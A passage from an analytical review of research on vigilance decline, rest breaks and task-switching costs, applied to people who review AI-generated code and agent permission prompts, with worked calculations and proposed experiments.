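| More ovals | 109 | −0.043 (−0.065 to −0.020) | +41 (25 to 57) |

The published t values for rest are 2.29 for A′, the measure of sensitivity, and 5.55 for response time, but the confidence intervals imply the reverse, so the two values appear to be swapped. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gain in sensitivity after a rest than for the change in response time.

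If the false alarm rate had stayed at 10% throughout, the changes in A′ would mean that the hit rate rose from about 64% to 80% after a rest and from 63% to 70% after the verbal memory task. It would have fallen from 68% to 55% among students who kept watching ovals. These figures are illustrations, since the real false alarm rates may have changed as well.

By the final block, the students who kept going had also watched ovals for nearly two minutes longer than everyone else. An interruption that only paused the decline, without any recovery, would therefore look helpful by comparison. A′ for the students who kept going fell by 0.043 over two further blocks, or about 0.02 per block, so a pause alone should have led to a loss of about 0.02. The spatial memory task may have acted only as a pause. Sensitivity rose clearly after rest and probably after the verbal memory task, so those students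 seem to have recovered somewhat. The result for letter detection falls between those for the spatial and verbal memory tasks.

The smaller experiment, with 266 students, is less favourable to switching. It had only three groups and shorter blocks of 53 seconds, and it compared the final block with the average of the first two.

| During the interruption | Students | Change in A′ | Change in response time (ms) |
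|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 90 | +0.016 | +18 |
| Letter detection | 84 | −0.024 | +33 |
| More ovals | 92 | −0.025 | +70 |

Here, students who switched to letter detection lost as much sensitivity as those who never stopped watching ovals, although they slowed down less. In the larger experiment, the group that switched to letter detection had come out 0.047 ahead of the group that continued. The two results differ a lot for samples of this size. The shorter blocks may have given students less to recover from, or one of the results may be due to chance.

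Short detection tasks are also imprecise. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, a 2022 review by Schumann and colleagues, points out that tasks with rare targets measure recovery less reliably than tasks that require constant responses, because each person produces few data points. In the 53-second blocks, each student saw eight targets, so each miss lowered the student's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points.

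Applying these results to a working day takes some guesswork. In the larger experiment, the rest was half as long as the work before it, which for a reviewer would mean a 15-minute break after half an hour. Nobody knows whether recovery depends on that proportion or on the length of the rest. A decline that sets in within minutes may also have different causes from one that builds up over an afternoon.

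### What the order of the results proves

Helton and Russell base their main argument on how the groups ranked. They assume that people recover more during an interruption when it uses less of the mental resources the vigil requires. Watching for distant ovals takes sustained attention and memory for positions. Letter detection also takes sustained attention, and the spatial memory task also takes memory for positions, while the verbal memory task requires neither in the same way. On this assumption, the group that rested should do best, followed by the verbal memory group, then the letter detection and spatial memory groups in either order, and finally the group that worked continuously.

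The prediction allows two of the 120 possible orders of the five groups, so a random order would match it 1.7% of the time. Both measures matched the prediction, although they ranked letter detection and spatial memory differently.

A random order is too weak a comparison, though, because many people with no theory of attention would guess that rest comes first and continuous work last. With those two places fixed, only six orders remain for the other three tasks, and two of them fit the prediction, so the chance of a match is one in three. The only remaining evidence about overlapping resources is that the verbal memory group finished ahead of the letter detection and spatial memory groups.

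The groups were also closer than their ranks suggest. The published intervals imply that the verbal memory group scored 0.020 higher on A′ than the letter detection group, with a 95% interval from about −0.014 to 0.054. The rest group scored 0.029 higher than the verbal memory group, but that interval also includes zero (about −0.002 to 0.060), as does the interval for their difference in response time. "Rest is best" is a reasonable reading of both experiments, but the larger one does not rule out that a well-chosen task restores detection about as well.

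Helton and Russell argue that monotony cannot explain the order, because watching a countdown is hardly more stimulating than a memory task with new letters every few seconds. They consider whether resting students relieved the monotony by daydreaming, but reply that this wouldn't explain why verbal memory did better than spatial memory. This is a fair point against a simple monotony account. However, Helton and Russell acknowledge that the tasks may also have differed in overall difficulty, in which case the order might reflect the total amount of work rather than its type.

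In 2017, the same researchers varied the type and amount of work in the interruption separately. The vigil again required judgements about position. The six conditions were rest, continuous work and four versions of the n-back task, in which people follow a sequence and report when an item matches the one shown n steps earlier. The items were either verbal or spatial, and n was either one or three. Rest again ranked first and continuous work last, and the full ranking was one of two that the researchers had predicted, out of 720 possible.

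The odds of 2 in 720 (0.3%) again overstate the evidence. If rest and continuous work are fixed at the two ends, only 24 orders remain. Most people would also expect the one-step version of a task to be less tiring than the three-step version, which leaves six. If the researchers predicted, as their account implies, that the easy verbal task would do best of the four and the hard spatial task worst, two of those six orders would match. The follow-up is still useful as a replication, because rest and continuous work finished in the same places as in 2015.

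Experiments in which people do both tasks at once give mixed support for the idea of overlap. Helton and Russell cite one, with only 12 participants, in which sensitivity on a spatial vigilance task declined when people also had to remember positions but not when they had to remember something else. *Working memory load and the vigilance decrement* reports a much larger experiment, in which 745 people watched for letters or digits while doing a second task. Verbal and spatial memory tasks both made the decline steeper than matched tasks without memory. These results suggest that any mental work interferes with vigilance to some extent, and similar work perhaps a little more.

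Based on the 2017 results, the researchers recommend interruptions that overlap as little as possible with the vigil. That is easy when the choice is between letters and dots. It is much less clear what a code reviewer should switch to, because prose also involves reading, remembering definitions and following an argument. A task that looks different, such as comparing two screen layouts, might overlap less, but no one has measured this.

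### Demanding tasks that helped

Switching to a hard task should help little, or even hurt performance, if that task uses up the same mental resources as the monitoring task. *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* tested this with about 160 people who watched for visual targets defined by their position. One group worked without interruption, another rested in the middle, and a third switched to a demanding task that also involved visual and spatial judgement.

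People who worked straight through became slower to respond, and both the rest and the demanding task reduced this slowing. The three groups did not differ in how accurately they detected targets. For a reviewer with no deadline, catching more errors matters much more than responding faster.

Some of the benefit of rest may also have come from people responding more hastily. In the rest group, people whose responses sped up the most after the interruption tended to do worse on hits (a correlation of 0.27, with borderline statistical significance). The group that did the demanding task showed no such trade-off.

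In a second experiment, people rated the demanding task as harder than the vigil on all six scales of a standard workload questionnaire, including mental demand, effort and frustration. They found the vigil more boring and less motivating, and their minds wandered more often during it. The researchers conclude that a break in the monotony can reduce the decline even if the break requires more work.

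This result conflicts with the depletion account less than it seems to. In Helton and Russell's larger experiment, students who switched to spatial memory also slowed by only 18 milliseconds, compared with 41 for those who kept watching ovals. A demanding task can therefore be better than no interruption even if it shares resources with the vigil, because people at least stop doing the vigil for a while. The 2017 experiment would have needed a second task that was just as hard but didn't involve space to test the role of overlap.

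Chen and colleagues compared switching tasks with resting during a session of about 30 minutes. Their 45 students pressed a key for every digit except 3, which made up 14.3% of the 1,120 digits. The task resembles approving an agent's permission prompts, where the reviewer nearly always clicks "approve" and has to stop before the rare bad one. Halfway through, 17 students spent three minutes on a Stroop task, in which they responded to the colour of a word that might name a different colour. Another 15 watched a landscape film for three minutes, and 13 continued with the digits.

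Accuracy fell significantly only in the group without an interruption. The loss was smaller after the Stroop task than with no interruption (p = 0.042), while the difference between the film and no interruption was not significant (p = 0.10). The two estimated effects were nearly the same, at 0.29 for the Stroop task and 0.25 for the film on the log-odds scale, so the results do not show that the Stroop task helped and the film did not. The groups were so small that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two of them only if the true difference was at least about one standard deviation.

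"Accuracy" here includes the presses for common digits, which made up 86% of the trials, so it is not a hit rate. A model that uses people's errors and response times to estimate how quickly they gather evidence, and how much they require before responding, is more informative. In the uninterrupted and Stroop groups, people became slower to gather the evidence they needed to hold back on a 3, but the group that watched the film did not. The Stroop group seems to have compensated by requiring more evidence before responding, though this change was not reliably larger than in the uninterrupted group. If both findings hold up, a rest preserves people's ability to recognise the rare item, while a switch makes them more careful but does not stop that ability from declining.

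Neither interruption affected mind wandering. The students reported 34 times whether they were on task, and the share of off-task reports rose over the session in all three groups. The accuracy benefits appeared only in the few seconds before students reported being on task. A three-minute switch may therefore do little for a reviewer whose mind is already wandering.

*Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* distinguishes three aspects of rest: getting some distance from the task, changing the type of activity and recovering energy. A film offers distance and a new activity, while a blank screen with a countdown offers little except time to recover. The scenery in the film probably does not matter much. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* describes a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments, which found no significantly greater benefit from nature images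 than from the control conditions.

### Variety within a single task

A manager could also vary the work within the review queue, so that reviewers would not have to leave it. *Sustained attention and hypovigilance* (2006), a study of drivers' loss of alertness, distinguishes the monotony of a task that requires only simple responses from the monotony of an environment that is visually repetitive and predictable. Changing the question reviewers answer would relieve the first kind, and changing the material they review would relieve the second.

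Changes in appearance alone improved detection in some early work but did not prevent it from declining in the 2011 experiment on brief switches. In another experiment, a sudden visual cue just before every item slowed the loss of sensitivity, but only if the items came at regular intervals. When the timing was irregular, the cues raised overall sensitivity but did not slow its decline. Regular timing also helped without the cues, so making a task less predictable can make it harder without keeping people alert.

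Mixing two kinds of material has a clearer disadvantage. In *Focusing and Switching Attention During a Mixed Modality Auditory-Visual Vigilance Task* (2022), Peltier, Guillory and colleagues gave 333 people recruited online a series of 1,000 items, one every two seconds. Half were the letters "b" and "p" on a screen and half were the matching sounds, in random order. One group responded only to a target letter, a second only to a target sound, and a third to both.

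| Targets | Hit rate when following one sense | Hit rate when following both |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 79% | 59% |
| Letters | 69% | 57% |

Following both senses lowered the hit rate even though it doubled the number of targets, which would normally raise the hit rate. Going by Peltier and colleagues' item counts, targets made up 8% of the series for people who followed one sense and 16% for those who followed both. (The 9% and 19% in their text appear to be ratios of targets to non-targets.) Detection did not decline significantly in any group over the 45 minutes, perhaps because people were still learning to tell the items apart. The experiment therefore can't show whether alternating between senses prevents a decline.

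The data are also noisy. People who were supposed to follow only one sense responded to 24% of the items in the other, which suggests that many were confused or careless. The results do not include false alarm rates for the group that followed both senses, so that group's lower hit rate could reflect a stricter criterion, poorer discrimination or both.

A queue that alternates between code and prose item by item would be closer to this experiment than to a switch between separate blocks of work, because reviewers would have to keep two sets of possible errors in mind at once. Switching only after a long stretch of each material avoids that problem, although returning to the first material also takes some time.

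### Goal and material varied separately

None of these experiments was designed to vary the goal and the material independently. *Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement* combined goal switches with rest breaks, and the 2017 n-back experiment combined the type of material with the amount of work. Radović and Manzey's *Effects of Complexity and Similarity of an Interruption Task on Resilience* varied the complexity of an interruption and whether it was verbal or spatial, but its 44 participants followed a fixed eight-step procedure rather than looking for rare targets.

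Helton and Russell's larger experiment comes closest, because four of its five groups roughly fit a two-by-two table. The numbers are the changes in A′ from before to after the interruption.

| | Same material (positions on a screen) | New material (letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Same question (watch for a target) | −0.043 (more ovals) | +0.004 (letter detection) |
| New question (does it match what you saw?) | −0.011 (spatial memory) | +0.024 (verbal memory) |

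Sensitivity was highest when both the question and the material changed, and lowest when neither did. The condition with no change (top left cell) is hard to compare with the rest because those students never left the vigil. Changing only the material gave an A′ 0.015 higher than changing only the question, but response times were 7 milliseconds slower. Both differences are well within the range of chance.

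The verbal memory group, which switched to both a new question and new material, did 0.035 better on A′ than the spatial memory group, which switched only to a new question. The 95% interval only just excludes zero. This is the best evidence that the material matters, but it fits two explanations equally well. Letters may have helped because they were a change from looking at positions, or because they spared the spatial memory that the vigil had used. Having some students judge the colour of the ovals could have distinguished between these explanations, because they would have seen the same material but used spatial memory much less.

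Someone could run a cleaner version with AI output. Reviewers would check AI-written code for security flaws for half an hour, spend ten minutes on a task that depends on their group, and then check the code for another half hour. During the ten minutes, one group would continue with the code, and a second would check similar code for correctness. A third would still look for security flaws, but in a written setup guide, and a fourth would check the guide for factual errors. A fifth would rest. The researchers would have to choose tasks of similar difficulty and then compare how many planted flaws each group caught in the second half hour.

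The main obstacle is the number of errors needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 76% to 84%, the researchers would need about 390 planted errors in each condition, and somewhat more because reviewers differ in ability. The programmers who judged assertions took about 100 seconds on each one, and at that pace a reviewer would get through 18 items in half an hour. If 5% of the items contained errors, each reviewer would see about one error, and the study would need more than 400 people in each condition. If the items were permission prompts that took five seconds each, a reviewer would see 18 errors in the same time, and a little over 20 people in each condition might be enough.

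## What switching costs when the work is reviewing AI output

A longer switch may restore some of a reviewer's ability to detect errors, but it takes time, and the reviewer may be slower or less accurate just after returning. Someone who has been approving short permission prompts probably loses only a few seconds. Someone halfway through a large code change may have to reread it, which can outweigh the benefit of the switch.

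### Slower responses after a change of task

Psychologists measure switch cost with very simple tasks. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed people pairs of characters and had them classify either the digit as odd or even or the letter as a consonant or vowel. In most of the experiments, the task changed on every second trial, so people always knew which task came next. They still responded more slowly after a change. The delay shrank as preparation time increased to 0.6 seconds, but much of it remained even with 1.2 seconds. This remaining delay occurred only on the first trial of the new task.

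The delay also grew when the pair included a character that belonged to the other task. Changing the goal but not the material may have this drawback. If a reviewer has just checked some code for style, similar code may keep reminding them of style when they go back to looking for security flaws.

People also usually make more errors just after a switch, according to the review *Task switching* (2003). LaPlume and colleagues (2022) describe a further "mixing cost" when two tasks alternate within one block of work. People respond more slowly even when the task repeats, because they have to keep both tasks in mind and be ready for a change. Mixing costs tend to be larger than switch costs, which is a reason to review code and prose in separate blocks.

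Returning to a complicated task takes longer. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, had 375 students play a computer game in which they planned attacks with tanks. About 12 times in each 20-minute block, a different task interrupted the game for 30 to 45 seconds. They measured the resumption lag, which is the time from the end of the interruption to the first response in the game, and then timed the next nine responses. Across 13,377 interruptions, students took about 15 seconds to return to their normal speed and lost 4 to 5 seconds per interruption.

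Altmann and Trafton explain the gradual recovery by assuming that people retrieve their plans from memory one piece at a time, and that each piece makes the next easier to retrieve. In their model, the time for response number p after the interruption is

F × exp(1 − [1 + a + a² + … + a^(p−1)])

F is the time for the first response, and a is the strength of the link between neighbouring pieces. With the average values for the second block (F = 3.97 seconds and a = 0.504), the first response takes 4.0 seconds, the second 2.4 and the third 1.9, and later responses level off at about 1.4 seconds. Classifying a digit takes only one step, so people recover from that kind of switch by their second response.

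Four extra seconds of warning before an interruption shortened the resumption lag by only about one second. The study can't show whether people made more mistakes after an interruption, because errors were hard to define in the game.

Longer and more demanding interruptions make it harder to resume a task. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) found this for interruptions of up to a minute in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found the same in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, using a puzzle that people solve in a planned series of moves. In other experiments with this puzzle, they found that people resumed faster if they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, and more slowly if visual cues had changed by the time they returned. Such changes may also slow a reviewer if an agent keeps editing the code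 while they are away.

People may also keep thinking about the task they left, which Leroy (2009), in *Why is it so hard to do my work?*, calls attention residue. Jarrett (2009), in *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work*, describes how Leroy measured it. Eighty-four students worked on a word task, which some could not finish, and then decided whether strings of letters were real words. Students who recognised words from the earlier task unusually quickly were probably still thinking about it. Students who had finished the word task under time pressure showed less residue than the others. In another experiment, with 78 students, those who had finished under time pressure also did better at assessing job applicants afterwards.

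It therefore seems better to switch after finishing an output than halfway through, although in Leroy's experiments finishing was not enough unless there was also time pressure. Hurrying reviewers for this reason would be a mistake, because the students who finished under pressure were also the most confident that they had completed the task, and reviewers of AI-written code are often confident even when they have missed errors.

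### Rebuilding the context of a codebase

A code reviewer has to remember what a change is for, which parts of the program it affects and which doubts are still open, while an observer judging the length of lines has to remember one standard. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes how developers build this understanding by combining what they know about the program's purpose with details they find in the code. If people retrieve such knowledge piece by piece, as in Altmann and Trafton's model, the reviewer should take longer than the observer to recover from a switch.

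Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, recorded ten developers at a multinational software company during 34 real reviews, which lasted 19 minutes on average. The developers began by finding out the purpose and background of a change, then alternated between understanding the code, judging it and deciding what to look at next. After about a third of interruptions, they reread all the code from the beginning. After the rest, they went straight back to judging the code or planning their next step, but many still started from the first file. One developer said that rereading was faster than the first reading but still necessary.

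Suppose an interruption comes halfway through a 19-minute review and the developer rereads the first half at twice the original speed. The rereading takes almost five minutes. If developers reread after a third of interruptions and lose no time after the rest, the average loss is about 1.6 minutes, or around 20 times the loss in the tank game. This estimate is rough because the doubled speed is a guess and ten developers in one department are a small sample.

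Code from an agent may be harder to return to. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. The developers Heander and colleagues studied also relied on what they knew about the person who had written the code. One expected a change to include tests because the colleague who wrote it used to run the company's firmware test system. Reviewers may have less of this background when an agent wrote the change.

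In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2018), 31% of surveyed developers said that switching makes them forget the earlier task so that they can take in the new one. Their answers show that the problem is common, but they don't show how much time developers lose or whether they miss more errors.

The one controlled experiment that included code review is hard to interpret. Ma, Huang and Leach (2024), in *Breaking the Flow*, interrupted 20 students with pop-up messages and visits while they wrote, interpreted and reviewed code. A pop-up inviting students to another study added an average of 164.5 seconds to a code comprehension problem. The paper reports exactly the same delay for a different pop-up, with a standard error and p-value that are inconsistent with each other, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

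In the review task, neither pop-ups nor visits had a clear effect on their own. Students who got both an advertisement and a visit spent 30 minutes less on the task than students who had no visit, which is hard to believe as the effect of a brief interruption. The blog post *A paper to forget about* (Shape of Code, 2024) uses the paper as an example of vacuous research that won an award. That is harsh, but with 20 students split among so many combinations of interruptions, chance could easily produce such results.

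One result counts against the argument about context. Interruptions added 230 seconds to the easiest problem and only 24 seconds to the hardest, although a richer context should be harder to rebuild. All the programs were shorter than 30 lines, so students could reread them quickly, and the experiment doesn't test large codebases.

Better software may make it easier to return to a task. *ParallelPilot* (2026) presents a tool for developers who supervise several coding agents at once. Users reported that they could recover context more easily, but the tool did not make the agents' work easier to verify. The constant switching involved in supervising several agents may not keep people alert, since Rann and Almor found declines even when people divided their attention between two tasks.

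### An invented hour of review

Whether a switch is worthwhile depends on how much it restores the reviewer's hit rate and how long it takes. In an invented example, a reviewer's hit rate falls steadily from 80% to 68% over an hour. The average is 74%, so they catch 74 errors if the outputs they read contain 100.

Now suppose the reviewer switches between two review queues twice during the hour. Each switch restores the hit rate to 80% but takes 3 minutes, which leaves three blocks of 18 minutes. The hit rate falls by 0.2 percentage points a minute, so it drops to 76.4% by the end of each block and averages 78.2%. This average is higher than it would be without switching, but the reviewer has time for only 90% of the outputs and so catches fewer errors in the hour, about 70 (0.9 × 78.2).

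If each switch costs s minutes, each block lasts L = (60 − 2s)/3 minutes, and the number of errors caught is

(60 − 2s)/60 × (80 − 0.1 × L)

This equals 74 when s is about 1.6 minutes.

| Cost of each switch | Minutes left for review | Average hit rate | Errors caught in the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switches | 60 | 74.0% | 74 |
| 0 minutes | 60 | 78.0% | 78 |
| 1 minute | 58 | 78.1% | 75 |
| 1.6 minutes | 56.8 | 78.1% | 74 |
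| 3 minutes | 54 | 78.2% | 70 |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 78.3% | 65 |

A delay of 4 or 5 seconds, as in the tank game, is far below the break-even point, so switching could be worthwhile for short items such as permission prompts. If a reviewer switches partway through a code change and then has to spend five minutes rereading half of it, the delay is far above the break-even point. Switching after finishing a review should lose less time, because the reviewer has to learn the background of the next change anyway, though they may still forget how the wider codebase works.

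The example favors switching because it assumes that each switch fully restores detection. If each switch restored only half of the lost detection, the break-even point would be about 1 minute lost per switch. If the hit rate did not fall during the hour, as among airport screeners with an average workload, there would be nothing to restore and every switch would waste time.

### When every output needs a review

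The answer changes if the reviewer has to read every output, no matter how long it takes. Suppose the same outputs need 60 minutes of reading. Two 3-minute switches extend the work to 66 minutes and split the reading into three 20-minute blocks, with an average hit rate of 78%. The reviewer catches 78 errors instead of 74. Under this rule, switching always catches more errors, and the manager has to decide whether catching four more justifies six extra minutes.

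When errors are rare, switching can take a lot of time for each extra error it catches. If 1% of outputs contain an error and each output takes 100 seconds to check, an hour of reading covers 36 outputs with an average of 0.36 errors. Over 69 such hours, switching catches about one extra error and takes almost seven hours in total. If each output takes five seconds to check, an hour covers 720 outputs, and switching takes only about 21 minutes per extra error caught.

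The manager could instead use the six minutes to have a fresh colleague with an 80% hit rate reread a tenth of the outputs. The first reviewer would have missed about 2.6 of the ten errors in those outputs, and the colleague would catch about two of those if the two people's mistakes were independent. Switching does better in this example, but only because of the assumed full recovery.

### Rotating tasks and rotating reviewers

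Advice to "rotate" reviewers can mean that one person moves between tasks and later comes back, or that a different person takes over the queue. Someone who comes back has to refocus and recall the context. A replacement may arrive fresh but has to learn the context from scratch.

In the invented hour, suppose a fresh colleague takes over halfway through the review time and starts with a hit rate of 80%. The average hit rate rises from 74% to about 77%, but a handover longer than about 2.4 minutes cancels the gain in errors caught per hour. Explaining a complicated code change could easily take longer than that. The colleague also has to be fresh. If two reviewers swap queues, both have already been reviewing for half an hour and may still be tired.

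Switching reviewers might reduce complacency, since someone new to an AI system hasn't yet learned to trust it, but only if the new reviewer doesn't already use the same system elsewhere.

Current advice includes both kinds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes oversight among several people. It also suggests that people sometimes do the same task without AI, to help them keep the skills they need to judge its output. Maintaining those skills is a sensible reason for rotation, even if rotation does nothing for attention within a session. The paper reviews earlier research but does not test rotation.

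American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports similar advice from Leigh Coney, a consultant who suggests rotating AI reviews among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" and sometimes bringing in outside experts. He argues that outsiders lack the familiarity that leads to complacency. The article cites no experiment on whether rotated teams catch more errors, and a weekly change can't prevent a decline that happens within an hour. Airports also rotate screeners between jobs, but this only weakly supports the advice because breaks did not improve detection in the simulation with professional screeners.

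*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes giving reviewers a break or a different task when they miss a planted error. This would avoid interrupting people who are doing well, but a single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer's performance has declined. A reviewer with an 80% hit rate misses one planted error in five, and one whose rate has fallen to 68% misses about one in three. Waiting for two misses in a row would reduce the share of alarms that are false, since the first reviewer would miss both errors 4% of the time and the second 10%, but it would take longer to detect a real decline.

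### How to test switching directly

Short items would be most practical for an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to groups and varies the goal and the material separately. Reviewers could read a coding agent's proposed commands and flag any that go beyond what the user has authorised. At six seconds per command, they would judge 500 in 50 minutes, do something else for ten minutes and then judge another 500.

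| Group | Task during the ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Same goal, same material | Flag unauthorised commands, as before |
| Same goal, new material | Flag emails the agent is not authorised to send |
| New goal, same material | Decide whether each command would run without an error message |
| New goal, new material | Choose the clearer of two emails |
| Rest | No task, with a countdown to the end |

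At a prevalence of 2%, each 50-minute block would contain ten errors. Reviewers should know this rate and practise at it for at least 20 minutes, because airport screeners took about that long to settle on a criterion. Real errors may be much rarer, but at 0.1% each reviewer would see only one error on average across both blocks, and the experiment would need about ten times as many people.

The researchers would compare hit rates in the final block, allowing for how well each person did in the first. About 390 errors per group would be enough to detect a rise from 76% to 84% if all reviewers were equally good. Because their ability will vary, ten errors seen by one person provide less information than ten seen by different people. If the correlation between one person's results on any two errors is 0.1, each group needs about 75 people.

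It takes twice as many people, 150 in each group or 750 in total, to find out whether changing both the goal and the material adds eight percentage points beyond the separate effects of each change. The same sample could detect an average effect of about four points from changing the goal or the material.

The researchers should count false alarms as well as hits, record how long each command takes, and plant one error in the first two minutes after everyone returns. With 150 such errors in each group, they could see whether people are especially likely to miss errors just after a switch.

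This experiment would reveal little about the time lost rebuilding context, because each command is short. For code changes that take 100 seconds each to review, a 50-minute block would contain 30 changes and an average of 0.6 errors, so comparing even two groups would require about 650 people in each. A company could run this comparison more easily with its own reviewers by randomly choosing, each day, whether each person works straight through or switches halfway. About 65 reviewers doing one session a day for 20 working days would provide the 1,300 sessions needed. The company should count errors caught per hour of total working time, including the time reviewers spend finding their place again.
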